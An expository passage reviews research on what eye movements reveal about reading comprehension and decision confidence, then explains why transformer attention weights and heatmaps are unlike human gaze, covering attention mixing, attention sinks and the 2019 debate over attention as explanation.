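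In a 2025 experiment, Mézière tried to remove the test's influence on how people read. Sixty-two adults read nine passages of fiction, some with no further task and some with instructions to retell the story afterwards. Eye movements from both conditions helped predict how well people retold stories, and the same kinds of measures were useful in each. Gaze in ordinary reading therefore contains information about a person's ability to understand and remember stories. This is again a prediction about the person, because nobody had to retell the passages they read without a task.

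Some of that information is available without an eye tracker. Skilled readers tend to read faster, so *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (2026) uses words per minute as its main baseline. *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements* (2024) similarly uses reading time per word, because people read faster when they are looking for specific information. In the experiment with the three tests, gaze measures explained four times as much of the variation in scores as reading speed did for the YARC, three times as much for the GORT-5, but only 1.3 times as much for the WRAT-4.

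Studies also disagree about whether gaze predicts understanding less well after a delay. Gregg and D'Mello's predictions were much worse for questions asked after reading than during it, but gaze helped Caruso's 2022 program at least as much a week later. The unusual way D'Mello's laboratory triggered questions may explain the difference. If so, the AUROC of 0.88 is a poor guide to how well gaze predicts understanding in ordinary reading.

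### Combining gaze with brain activity

A long fixation may mean that the reader is working on a difficult word or has stopped paying attention. Caruso's 2026 study combined eye tracking with EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, to try to tell such cases apart. Earlier experiments suggested that EEG could help. They found that the brain's response about a tenth of a second after the eyes land on a word is weaker during mind wandering, and that the strength of this response predicted later comprehension.

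For each fixation, the researchers measured three brain responses, the fixation's duration, and the surprisal and frequency of the fixated word. They calculated how strongly these measures were linked in each of the 116 readers. In two of the three versions of the analysis, readers with stronger links within a fixation tended to score higher on comprehension. In the third, which kept short function words such as "the" and "in", the relation was weak and not significant.

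Mind wandering, which should have weakened the links, showed no relation to them in any version. The models, which also included prior knowledge and reading time, explained only 6% to 8% of the differences in link strength between readers. The researchers tested 24 relations between reader characteristics and link strength and found three significant, when about one would be expected by chance. The work, which Caruso's team presents as exploratory, compares readers' average scores, so it doesn't show that gaze and EEG together can identify which pages a reader understood.

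## Whether gaze and attention track a person's confidence

Eye movements only weakly reflect how well a reader understands a text. They might reflect confidence more clearly, because people become sure or unsure of a choice while still looking at the options, and an eye tracker can record hesitation. Psychologists mostly study this with simple preferences. For example, a hungry volunteer looks back and forth between two snacks, picks one, and rates their confidence in the choice.

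Preferences have no right answer, so researchers usually have people rate every snack beforehand. They count a choice as consistent if the person picks the snack with the higher rating, and they use consistency in place of accuracy.

### How looking at an option can raise confidence

The standard explanation of such choices is that the brain adds up noisy evidence for each option over time, and the person chooses whichever option first reaches a fixed total, called the bound. Brus, Aebersold and colleagues (2021), in *Sources of confidence in value-based choice*, used a version of this theory in which an option counts in full only while the person is looking at it. The rest of the time, a factor θ (theta), normally between 0 and 1, discounts it:

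weighted value: Sᵢ = gᵢvᵢ + (1 − gᵢ)θvᵢ

Here *vᵢ* is the person's rating of option *i*, and *gᵢ* is the share of looking time it received. If θ is 1, it makes no difference where people look. If θ is 0, they ignore whatever they aren't looking at. For options A and B, the rest of the calculation is:

relative evidence: R_A = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ(S_A − S_B))), and R_B = 1 − R_A

accumulated evidence: eᵢ grows by kRᵢ per second, plus noise

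confidence: B − e(loser)

The constants τ and *k* set how strongly the difference in value counts and how fast evidence builds up. *B* is the bound, and *e*(loser) is the evidence for the losing option at the moment of choice. If that evidence had nearly reached the bound too, the decision was close and confidence is low.

Suppose someone rates snack A at 8 and snack B at 6, and looks at A for 70% of the time. With θ at 0.5, the weighted value of A is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 6.8, and that of B is 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 6 = 3.9. If τ is 0.5 and both *k* and the bound are 1, evidence for A builds up at 0.81 per second and reaches the bound after 1.2 seconds. By then the evidence for B has reached 0.23, so confidence is 0.77. The table repeats this noise-free calculation for other gaze patterns with the same two snacks.

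| Share of gaze on A | Weighted value of A | Weighted value of B | Decision time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.8 | 3.9 | 1.2 s | 0.77 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 s | 0.53 |
| 30% | 5.2 | 5.1 | 2.0 s | 0.05 |

The person picks A, the snack they rated higher, in every row. The choice is equally good each time, but their confidence falls from 0.77 to 0.05 because of where they looked. With noise added, the person in the last row would pick B almost half the time.

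The discount also implies that people should be more confident when choosing between two snacks they love than between two they hardly care about, even if the ratings are equally far apart. With 70% of gaze on the better snack, ratings of 8 and 6 give a confidence of 0.77, compared with 0.61 for ratings of 3 and 1.

Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues (2020), in *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, found that 31 people choosing a snack to eat were more confident when both snacks were appealing. When the researchers instead asked them to pick the snack they would rather avoid, people were more confident when both were unappealing. Simulated choices showed the same reversal, but only if the simulation included the influence of gaze.

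In the experiment by Brus and colleagues, part of people's confidence was unrelated to how well they chose. The combined value of the two snacks had no reliable effect on consistency, but it affected confidence more than five times as strongly as the difference in their values did. This ratio is somewhat exaggerated because the researchers only used pairs whose ratings differed by 5% to 20% of the scale.

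The gap between bound and loser is only a rough account of confidence. Brus and colleagues compared it with a more elaborate account, in which people estimate the probability that they chose correctly from how long they took and how the decision process works. The more elaborate account predicted people's ratings better, both in their own data from 33 people and in data from 28 people in an earlier experiment.

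### Confidence that ignores shaky preferences

Brus and colleagues had participants rate 64 foods twice, without warning them about the second round. Someone who rates crisps at 8 and then at 5 a few minutes later doesn't have a firm opinion about crisps, and has less reason to be sure of any choice that involves them.

People chose less consistently between foods that they had rated inconsistently, but they were just as confident. People whose ratings varied more than other people's also made less consistent choices (a correlation of −0.53), but the correlation between rating variability and average confidence was −0.22 and not statistically significant. Two ratings per food give a crude measure of how firm a preference is. But the measure predicted less consistent choices, so its crudeness is unlikely to be the whole reason that it didn't predict lower confidence.

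The researchers also estimated how θ varied from one choice to the next. θ was higher when people were more confident, and in one version of the analysis it varied across nearly its full range. Brus and colleagues call θ "attentional effort". In their view, people sense how hard they worked to keep the other option in mind, and are more confident if they considered both fairly.

But nobody can observe θ directly, so the researchers inferred it from how strongly gaze influenced the choices. A strong preference that the ratings missed could also make people confident and reduce the influence of where they looked. Either way, gaze had the least influence on the choices people were most confident in, so a lopsided gaze pattern isn't a reliable sign of a confident choice.

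### Switching between options

Sepulveda and colleagues counted how often people's eyes moved from one option to the other, and found that people switched more when they were less confident. This replicated a result from the same laboratory, in Folke, Jacobsen and colleagues (2017), *Explicit representation of confidence informs future value-based decisions*. In that earlier experiment, people with low confidence in a choice were also more likely to change their minds when they faced the same choice again.

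People who take longer have more time to switch their gaze between the options, so the number of switches might just reflect how long they took. Sepulveda and colleagues included both switching and response time in the same statistical analysis, along with the values of the options. They also repeated the experiment with 32 other people, who judged which of two circles contained more dots or which contained fewer. The table shows how many standard errors each estimated effect on confidence was from zero.

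| Choice | Switching | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Snack to eat | −2.4 | −6.4 |
| Snack to avoid | −2.6 | −7.7 |
| Circle with more dots | −4.4 | −7.6 |
| Circle with fewer dots | −5.2 | −5.5 |

Switching gaze between options predicted confidence in its own right, but response time was a clearer predictor, much clearer for snacks and barely clearer for the circle with fewer dots. This comparison reflects how certain the effects are, not how large. The set-up may have made switching more informative than usual, because each option was visible only while the person looked at it. In ordinary viewing, people can compare two snacks partly through peripheral vision.

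### How the relation reverses after the decision

In Cos, Senel and colleagues (2025), *The relationship between confidence and gaze-at-nothing oculomotor dynamics during decision-making*, people answered questions such as whether they would rather have a nightmare about an evil clown or a witch. They saw pictures of both for four seconds. The pictures then disappeared, leaving two empty frames, and people answered by pressing a button.

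People kept looking from frame to frame although there was nothing left to see. The more often they did so before answering, the less confident they were. After answering, however, those who looked back and forth more were more confident. Cos and colleagues suggest that people were double-checking a choice they had already made.

The number of switches during the first four seconds, while the pictures were on the screen, was not reliably related to confidence. In a second experiment, the pictures never disappeared. The relations before and after the answer were in the same directions as in the main experiment, but neither was statistically significant. The second experiment had only 12 participants, half as many as the main one, so it may have been too small to detect them.

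The reversal makes it hard to read confidence from a whole recording. Switches before and after the answer relate to confidence in opposite ways, so a count that covers both could show no relation. A gaze heatmap would be even worse, because it doesn't show the order in which the person looked at things.

Time spent looking at the chosen option was a weaker sign of confidence. People who had looked longer at the option they then chose, or at its empty frame, tended to be more confident, with a correlation of 0.24 when the pictures had disappeared and 0.16 when they stayed. Of the results in these experiments, this one comes closest to supporting the idea that concentrated attention signals confidence. But the measure requires knowing which option the person chose, and because there was no right answer, it can't show whether the confidence was justified.

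*Post-Decision Gaze Reflects Implicit Confidence in Decisions* also found information in gaze after a choice. In three virtual-reality experiments with 115 people in total, participants predicted where a target would appear next, then looked towards that place. How closely their gaze matched the predicted place depended on how likely they were to be right.

### Pupils and blinks

Pupils widen with arousal and mental effort as well as in dim light, so researchers have wondered whether pupil size reveals confidence. In *What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell about change of mind*, Sanchez, Tomei and colleagues (2024) had 14 people look at a central point while a cloud of moving dots appeared on each side. The participants judged which cloud was moving closer to vertical, then said whether they were sure.

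Pupil size was unrelated to confidence, but from about half a second after the dots appeared, pupils widened faster on trials where people later said they were sure. People also blinked more around the time they answered when they were unsure.

These differences are too small to be much use on a single trial. At the best moment in the recording, a program trained on how fast the pupil widened could tell confident from unconfident trials 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program that used only response time was right 69% of the time, and adding the pupil data didn't make it more accurate.

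Results on pupil size are inconsistent. In *Eye-tracking as a lens into meta-reasoning* (2025), 54 students solved geometric problems while wearing eye-tracking glasses. Their average pupil size and the number of times they looked back at parts of the problem helped predict their confidence and success, and the best statistical model of confidence included both measures. The tasks may explain the difference, since solving a geometric problem takes sustained effort, while judging a cloud of dots takes about a second.

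The students' eye movements helped identify who solved more problems, but didn't reliably predict who was more confident or whose confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. For confidence, gaze seems to be better at sorting one person's answers than at comparing people, possibly because some people simply use higher numbers than others when they rate themselves. The reverse was true for expertise and reading.

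Of these measures, gaze switching before a choice has the best support. More switching predicted lower confidence in two laboratories and for snacks, dots and pictures. But for judging a person's confidence without asking them, response time would work at least as well.

### Directing attention without moving the eyes

None of these experiments can show that attention causes confidence, because people chose for themselves where to look. To test whether it does, researchers have participants keep their eyes still and use a cue to direct their covert attention.

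In *Selective Attention Increases Choice Certainty in Human Decision Making*, Zizlsperger, Sauvigny and Haarmeier (2012) had people stare at a central dot while an arrow cued them to attend to the left or right. Two patches of moving dots then appeared, one on each side, and a second arrow showed which patch to judge. This arrow pointed to the attended side 80% of the time. People chose one of four directions of motion and then either rated their certainty or bet 1 or 10 points on their answer.

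Attention made people more accurate, but on a common scale it raised their certainty more. People were surer of what they had attended to even when their answer was wrong. Two further experiments, which used colour instead of side as the cue, gave similar results, though in one the difference between certainty and accuracy fell just short of statistical significance.

*The Influence of Endogenous and Exogenous Spatial Attention on Decision Confidence* (Kurtz, Shapcott and colleagues, 2017) compares two ways of directing attention. In one, a line at the centre of the screen pointed to where a striped pattern would appear, so people could shift their attention there voluntarily. In the other, a dot flashed next to that place for 16 milliseconds and drew their attention by reflex. After the pattern disappeared, people turned a second pattern to match its angle and rated their confidence. The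 table shows the averages for 23 people.

| Cue | Error in the angle | Confidence (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5° | 0.65 |
| Flash (reflexive attention) | 25.1° | 0.66 |
| Line (voluntary attention) | 23.6° | 0.72 |

Both cues made people more accurate, but only the line made them more confident. People were more confident after the line than without a cue even on trials where they did equally well, so better performance doesn't explain the effect. Their eyes hadn't drifted towards the cued place, so the effect came from covert attention, which an eye tracker would not have detected.

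Other experiments have found different relationships between attention and confidence. In 2008, Wilimzig and colleagues reported that spatial attention improved performance without raising confidence. Rahnev and colleagues concluded in 2011 that attention makes people's subjective judgements more conservative. But Denison and colleagues argued in 2018 that people account for attention's effect on their uncertainty, both when they decide and when they judge their confidence.

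### How accuracy and confidence can separate

Signal detection theory shows how attention can produce all of these results. Suppose a person has to say whether a pattern tilts left or right, and the brain reduces what it sees to a single number. Positive numbers favour "right" and negative ones "left". Noise makes the number vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1. The number averages d′/2 when the pattern tilts right and −d′/2 when it tilts left, where d′ is the measure of sensitivity used in the inattentional blindness experiments.

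The person answers "right" if the number is above zero, and is confident if it is further from zero than some threshold. Attention improves the signal, represented here as a rise in d′ from 1 to 2. It may also change the threshold.

| Condition | Threshold | Right answers | Confident answers | Wrong answers given with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended | 1.00 | 69% | 38% | 22% |
| Attended, same threshold | 1.00 | 84% | 52% | 14% |
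| Attended, higher threshold | 1.34 | 84% | 38% | 6% |
| Attended, lower threshold | 0.50 | 84% | 76% | 42% |

The last column gives the share of wrong answers that the person is confident about. Accuracy depends only on d′ and is the same in all three attended conditions. Confidence also depends on the threshold and can stay the same or double.

Wilimzig's result and the effect of the flash in the experiment by Kurtz and colleagues both look like the row with the higher threshold. Saying that attention makes judgements more conservative also means that the threshold is higher for attended things. The results of Zizlsperger and colleagues look like the last row. If attention had only improved the signal, people should have been *less* confident in their wrong answers, as in the second row. They were more confident, so either the threshold must have dropped or attention must have amplified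 the noise along with the signal, which has the same effect here.

The table suggests that a single signal with a movable threshold is enough to explain Kurtz and colleagues' results, although they argue that only a separate mental process for confidence can do so. A separate process remains possible.

People's thresholds for saying they are sure can change for reasons unrelated to what they see. In the experiment by Sanchez and colleagues, participants answered and rated their confidence, then saw a partner's answer and could change their own. They said they were sure of their first answer 63% of the time when they believed the partner was another person, and 59% of the time when they believed it was a machine. The accuracy of their first answers didn't differ significantly between the two conditions.

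### Why the attention experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as tracking. *Temporal attention causes systematic biases in visual confidence* (Recht, Mamassian and de Gardelle, 2019) lists the 2012 experiments among those suggesting that people take attention into account when judging their confidence, since confidence and accuracy both rose. Zizlsperger and colleagues present the same experiments as evidence that confidence and accuracy diverge, which also fits the data, since the two rose by different amounts.

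The tasks also differ. Wilimzig's participants had to answer as fast and as accurately as possible, so they may have rated their confidence before it had fully formed. They also had only two possible answers, and Kurtz and colleagues suspect that the attended condition was so easy that people were underconfident. Tasks with four possible directions, or with any angle as a possible answer, leave more room for confidence to rise.

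People's knowledge of their own attention may also matter. In the 2012 experiments, the second arrow showed them on every trial whether they had been attending to the correct side. People who had been attending to the wrong side had good reason to doubt their answer, while those who had been attending to the correct side may have felt justified in being confident whatever they had seen. The line in the 2017 experiment was also hard to miss, but people may not have realized how much a brief flash had helped them. This would explain why only the line raised confidence, but none of these experiments tested the explanation directly. A possible counterexample is an earlier study of reflexive cues by Recht and colleagues, which they list among those in which confidence did take attention into account.

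In their 2019 experiment, people underestimated how much attention had helped them. Thirty-two participants watched the letters of the alphabet appear in random order, about 12 per second, with two of them circled. They then reported both circled letters and rated their confidence in each.

People often miss the second of two letters if it comes about a fifth of a second after the first, a lapse known as the attentional blink. But they usually do well if it follows immediately, apparently because a single burst of attention covers both letters. In this experiment, people reported an immediately following letter as accurately as one that came more than half a second later, but they were no more confident than during the blink. All 32 participants were less confident than their accuracy warranted.

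They could still tell their better answers from their worse ones, since they rated correct letters higher than wrong ones, but their ratings were consistently too low. Recht and colleagues suggest that people may have worried about mixing up the order of two letters so close together. A repeat of the experiment with 29 people, who rated only one letter per trial, gave the same result.

Confidence was also misplaced when attention arrived late. When the gap between the two letters was longer, people tended to report a letter that came just after the marked one. They were more confident in these errors than when they wrongly reported a letter from before it. Their confidence reflected how strongly a letter had registered, and the late attention had strengthened the wrong letter.

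### What a prediction of confidence reveals about accuracy

Even with a badly placed threshold, people may be able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Schurger, Kim and Cohen (2015), in *Paradoxical Interaction between Ocular Activity, Perception, and Decision Confidence*, measured this ability with another version of d′. People judged whether a barely visible drawing showed a face or a house, and then bet 5 or 20 cents on their answer:

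type-2 d′ = z(share of right answers with a high bet) − z(share of wrong answers with a high bet)

A value of zero means the bets are unrelated to accuracy. Like AUROC, this measure tends to improve when the task gets easier, so Schurger and colleagues also used a version that corrects for this. In the table above, the uncorrected measure rises from 0.65 without attention to 1.30 with attention and the same threshold.

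In their experiment, people identified the drawings more accurately on trials where their gaze was less steady, but placed their bets less wisely. A change in how willing they were to bet high couldn't explain this. Only seven people had usable eye data, and the tracker was too slow to detect the smallest eye movements and may have mistaken small changes in the pupil for movement. If the result holds up, less steady gaze would indicate both more accurate answers and less trustworthy confidence.

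Even when confidence is a decent guide to accuracy, much of that information is lost when someone has to infer the confidence from the eyes. In the experiment by Sanchez and colleagues, people were right 76% of the time, and they said they were sure of 67% of their right answers and 42% of their wrong ones. From these averages and the two programs' success rates, we can estimate how accurate people would be on trials that each source marks as confident or unsure. This assumes that pupils and response times are related to accuracy only through confidence.

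| Source | Right when marked confident | Right when marked unsure |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own rating | 83% | 64% |
| Response time | 79% | 72% |
| Speed of pupil widening | 77% | 75% |

The person's own rating separates the trials by 19 percentage points, while the pupil separates them by about one. The true figure for the pupil may be a little higher, because pupils also widened slightly faster before right answers, regardless of the person's confidence. Still, asking the person, when possible, is better than measuring the pupil.

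Asking people how confident they are sometimes doesn't help either. In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2024), 19 junior doctors diagnosed 12 written cases. Each case came with a diagnosis supposedly suggested by a colleague, which was wrong in half of the cases. The doctors were right 57% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong.

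| Suggestion | Doctor's diagnosis | Cases | Confidence | Time on evidence for the correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right | 64 | 67% | 4.0 s |
| Correct | Wrong | 48 | 64% | 3.9 s |
| Wrong | Right | 22 | 64% | 6.3 s |
| Wrong | Wrong | 88 | 67% | 3.9 s |

The doctors' confidence differed by no more than a few points between right and wrong diagnoses. Even an eye tracker that measured their confidence perfectly would therefore not have helped identify which diagnoses to trust. The doctors rated their confidence only after finishing all 12 cases, with each patient's history in front of them again, so they may not have remembered how sure they had felt at the time.

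Their gaze did differ when the suggested diagnosis was wrong. Doctors who rejected the suggestion and got the case right had spent about 60% longer on the evidence for the correct diagnosis than those who got it wrong. Time spent on the evidence for the incorrect diagnosis made no difference. Staal and colleagues think the successful doctors more likely knew what to look for than found the answer by looking longer. When the suggestion was wrong, time spent on the relevant evidence was a better clue to whether the diagnosis was right than the doctor's confidence was.

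## How attention weights differ from gaze

Gaze is a weak guide to the quality of an answer even in people, and anyone who reads a model's attention map like a gaze recording also assumes that attention weights work like fixations. That assumption has several parts:

1. Attention is scarce, so a model that attends to one place neglects others.
2. Weight on a patch of an image is weight on what that patch shows.
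3. The larger the weight, the more the model takes in.
4. What the model takes in from the highlighted places determines its answer.
5. Models whose attention resembles human gaze perform better.

### Reading every position at once

People see sharply only near the point of fixation, so a radiologist looking at the heart can't inspect the edge of the lung at the same time.

Unlike the eye, a transformer receives the corner of an image in as much detail as the middle, and each head computes a weight for every patch at the same time. The weights in a head sum to 1, so giving one patch more weight leaves less for the others, but every head has its own total. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) trained small captioning models, some of which had 32 heads that each spread their weights over 196 patches. If one of those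 heads puts almost no weight on a patch, any of the other 31 can still put most of its weight there.

Models have something like a sequence of fixations when they write, because they compute new attention weights for every word. *Gaze Heads* (2026) describes a small group of heads in vision-language models that behave somewhat like human gaze, which tends to land on each object as a person mentions it. Averaging the weights over the whole answer into a single map loses this order.

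### What a patch contains after several layers

The vector for an image patch starts out describing only that patch. Each layer then mixes in information from other patches. In most vision-language models, this mixing begins in a separate image encoder, before any image information reaches the part that generates the answer.

Attention rollout is a method for estimating the mixing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives its formula, which multiplies one matrix per layer:

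rollout = product over all layers of (A + I) / 2

Here *A* contains the layer's attention weights. The identity matrix *I* represents each position's existing vector, to which the transformer adds the output of attention.

Suppose that an image has only two patches, one of the heart and one of the lung. In the first layer, the heart position puts 0.3 of its weight on itself and 0.7 on the lung, while the lung position puts 0.1 on the heart and 0.9 on itself. By the formula, the heart position then contains 65% heart and 35% lung, and the lung position contains 5% heart and 95% lung. In the next layer, the answer token puts 0.8 of its weight on the heart position and 0.2 on the lung position. The information it takes in comes from:

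heart patch: 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.53

lung patch: 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.47

A heatmap of the second layer would show four times as much attention on the heart as on the lung, although the two patches contributed almost equally. Real models have dozens of layers where this can happen. Rollout is only an estimate, because it ignores the value vectors.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) found signs of such mixing in text classifiers. They removed words from the attention step, starting with the largest weight, until the classifier changed its decision. They often had to remove a large share of the words when the classifier first passed the text through a recurrent network, an older design that carries information from word to word across the whole text. The decision changed much sooner if words could only mix with their close neighbours, and sooner still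 if they couldn't mix at all.

### Attention sinks

Large weights often fall on tokens with hardly any content, such as the marker at the beginning of a text, a full stop or a patch of plain background. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) named these tokens "attention sinks". According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used language models.

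The usual explanation is that the weights have to sum to 1. A head can't set all its weights to zero when no token is relevant, so the surplus goes to a token that is always available and does little harm.

Sinks can make a heatmap misleading. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that in one translation model, the end-of-sentence marker takes about 83% of the attention and the words only about 12%. If software leaves out the markers and rescales the rest, a word with 6% of the attention will appear to have about half.

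Images have sinks too. *See What You Are Told* (2025) found that some patches receive large weights even though they are irrelevant to the word the model is processing. The vectors of these patches have extreme values in the same few components as the vector of the beginning-of-text marker, which suggests that both are sinks. A large weight on the background therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model was distracted or made up its answer.

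Sinks do have some use, however. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a model that keeps only recent text in memory. Its predictions become drastically worse when it loses the first few tokens, but keeping four of them restores its predictions. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), removing sinks completely made models worse, but weakening the sinks helped.

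Researchers disagree about what attention sinks do. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks keep a model from mixing information between tokens too much. Others think models use sinks to store information for later, and *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work that found sinks encode information about the input as a whole.

Whether a model has attention sinks depends partly on its design. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) describes models with an added gate that can shrink a head's output towards zero. These models had no sink at the first token.

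### Why a larger weight can contribute less

The toy calculation at the start showed that a patch with a tiny value contributes little, however large its weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, turned this into a measurement. Attention first transforms each token's vector *x* into another vector, *f(x)*, which combines the value with the head's output matrix, and then multiplies it by the weight *a*. They propose measuring the length of the result:

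contribution = ‖a f(x)‖ = a × ‖f(x)‖

This example has two tokens, a separator between two sentences and the word "enlarged".

| Token | Weight | Transformed vector | Length | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.8 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| "enlarged" | 0.2 | (1.2, 1.6) | 2.0 | 0.40 |

The separator has four times the weight of "enlarged" but contributes a fifth as much to the output. Both vectors point in the same direction, so their lengths add up to an output length of 0.48, and "enlarged" accounts for 83% of it.

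Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT, an older language model from Google, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Separators and punctuation received very large weights, but their vectors were short, so they contributed little. The correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Correcting for length therefore matters most for sinks. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found unusually short value vectors for the first token in newer models too.

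Even the corrected measure doesn't show how a token affects the answer. Suppose the later layers respond only to the direction (−0.8, 0.6). The vector for "enlarged" is perpendicular to it, since −0.8 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 1.6 = 0, so the word would not affect the answer despite its large contribution.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers began to test whether the words with the largest weights are the reason for a model's answer. For *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained recurrent networks with an attention layer on tasks such as judging film reviews and recognizing diabetes in hospital notes. They then changed the weights without changing the rest of the network.

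Jain and Wallace found that shuffling the attention weights at random often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that still gave nearly the same output. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the network predicted that the review was negative with equal confidence in both cases.

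Gradients measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word. Their average correlation with the attention weights ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the tasks. With a simple encoder that doesn't mix information between words, the averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.84, which suggests that mixing caused much of the mismatch.

There were exceptions. When the network recognized diabetes, changing the attention weights usually changed its output, probably because a few words in the notes revealed the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that gradients aren't a perfect measure of importance.

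Serrano and Smith tested a weaker claim, that the weights show which vectors matter to the attention layer itself, regardless of which words the information came from. Removing the vector with the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in the classifiers they examined most closely, removing that vector changed the decision in only about 9% to 14% of cases.

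Some of this is due to redundancy, because several sentences may each be enough to identify a topic. But redundancy can't explain why another ranking did better. Serrano and Smith also removed vectors in order of how strongly the decision responded to each attention weight. In every classifier that mixed information across words, this order needed fewer removals to change the decision than ranking by the weights themselves at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. They concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance.

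In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and searched separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any trained network would produce such weights. Finding a second explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones. This barely reduced performance on two news datasets, so those tasks were of little use for studying attention. They then trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions with different weights. The networks succeeded, but their weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found.

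Finally, they gave different sets of weights to a simple model that processes each word without its context. The table shows the model's F1 score for each set. F1 combines the share of cases the model finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.888 |
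| Original network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to use different weights | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model most, so they contained information about which words matter. But in a task about types of anaemia, the alternative weights worked just as well.

The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which matches how the network reached its answer. They agree with the other side that very different weights can lead to the same predictions, and they warn against treating attention as the one faithful explanation. Anyone who trusts an answer because of its heatmap needs the heatmap to be a faithful explanation.

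Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) added in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* that the pattern of weights can itself carry information. For example, a network could put its weight on a comma in positive reviews and on a full stop in negative ones. Later layers could then identify a review's sentiment from which mark received the weight, although neither mark has anything to do with sentiment.

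Researchers still disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's decisions. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper, treats it as agreed that attention maps provide at least one explanation of how a model works. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes raw attention weights as unreliable evidence of what caused a decision, but says people still use them widely for debugging.

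*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the early experiments mostly used encoder models that classify text, so their numbers may not apply to models that write text. The reasons for caution still apply, because mixing and sinks also occur in transformers. Many researchers have stopped arguing over heatmaps and now intervene on individual heads, a shift that *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces to the 2019 dispute.

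### How closely model attention resembles gaze

*Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) was the first large comparison of human and model attention. People used a mouse to sharpen the parts of a blurred image that someone would need to see to answer a question. The resulting maps show what people considered relevant, which may differ from where they would have looked. Different people's maps had a correlation of 0.62 with each other, while the best model's maps had a correlation of only 0.26 with people's.

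A program that predicts where people look when they have no particular task matched the human maps better than the models did, with a correlation of 0.50, mainly because it favours the middle of the image. When Das and colleagues excluded human maps that also favoured the middle, the program's correlation fell to −0.06 and the best model's to 0.11. As with the lung outline in chest X-rays, much of the apparent agreement had little to do with the question.

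Christian and colleagues compared gaze directly with attention weights. They recorded 49 students as they looked at 200 photographs and either described the scene or said what a person in it was paying attention to. Captioning models did the same tasks. Some wrote captions with a transformer and others with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. For the transformers, the researchers used whichever of the 32 heads matched gaze best.

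| | Match with gaze, as % of the match between people | Patches effectively attended (of 196) | Similarity of maps for the two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 18–26 | 0.66 |
| LSTM models | 81–89% | About 195 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Transformer models | 47–74% | 91–148 | 0.34–0.35 |

The LSTM models matched gaze best although their weights were almost the same everywhere. They could do so because the comparison ranked the patches by weight and ignored the size of the differences. A heatmap that stretched these tiny differences over the full colour range could look convincingly like human gaze. Christian and colleagues suggest that spreading attention widely may have helped, because people also look around to find out what is in a scene.

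The percentages also make the match sound closer than it is. Two people's gaze maps had an average correlation of only about 0.25 to 0.27, so even the best model's correlation with an individual's gaze was below 0.25.

*Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) is more favourable to the analogy. It found that large models can match how people's gaze changes with their goal, without any training on gaze.

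*Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) asked GPT-4o and other models to predict where people would look in 33 images. The models did better than chance, but predicting people's gaze doesn't measure a model's own attention weights, so we have to check what such studies measure.

### Whether closer resemblance goes with better performance

Das and colleagues found that the more accurate of two kinds of model also had attention slightly closer to people's. It answered 62.1% of questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the other, and its best correlation with human attention maps was 0.26 rather than 0.25. Such a small difference between only two models is weak evidence that more accurate models attend more like people.

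In *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020), Sood, Tannert and colleagues compared the gaze of 23 people with the attention of three kinds of model while both answered questions about film plots. For two older kinds, including LSTMs, more of the models answered correctly when their attention was closer to people's gaze, with correlations of about 0.7. For the transformer XLNet, the correlation was 0.16 and not statistically significant.

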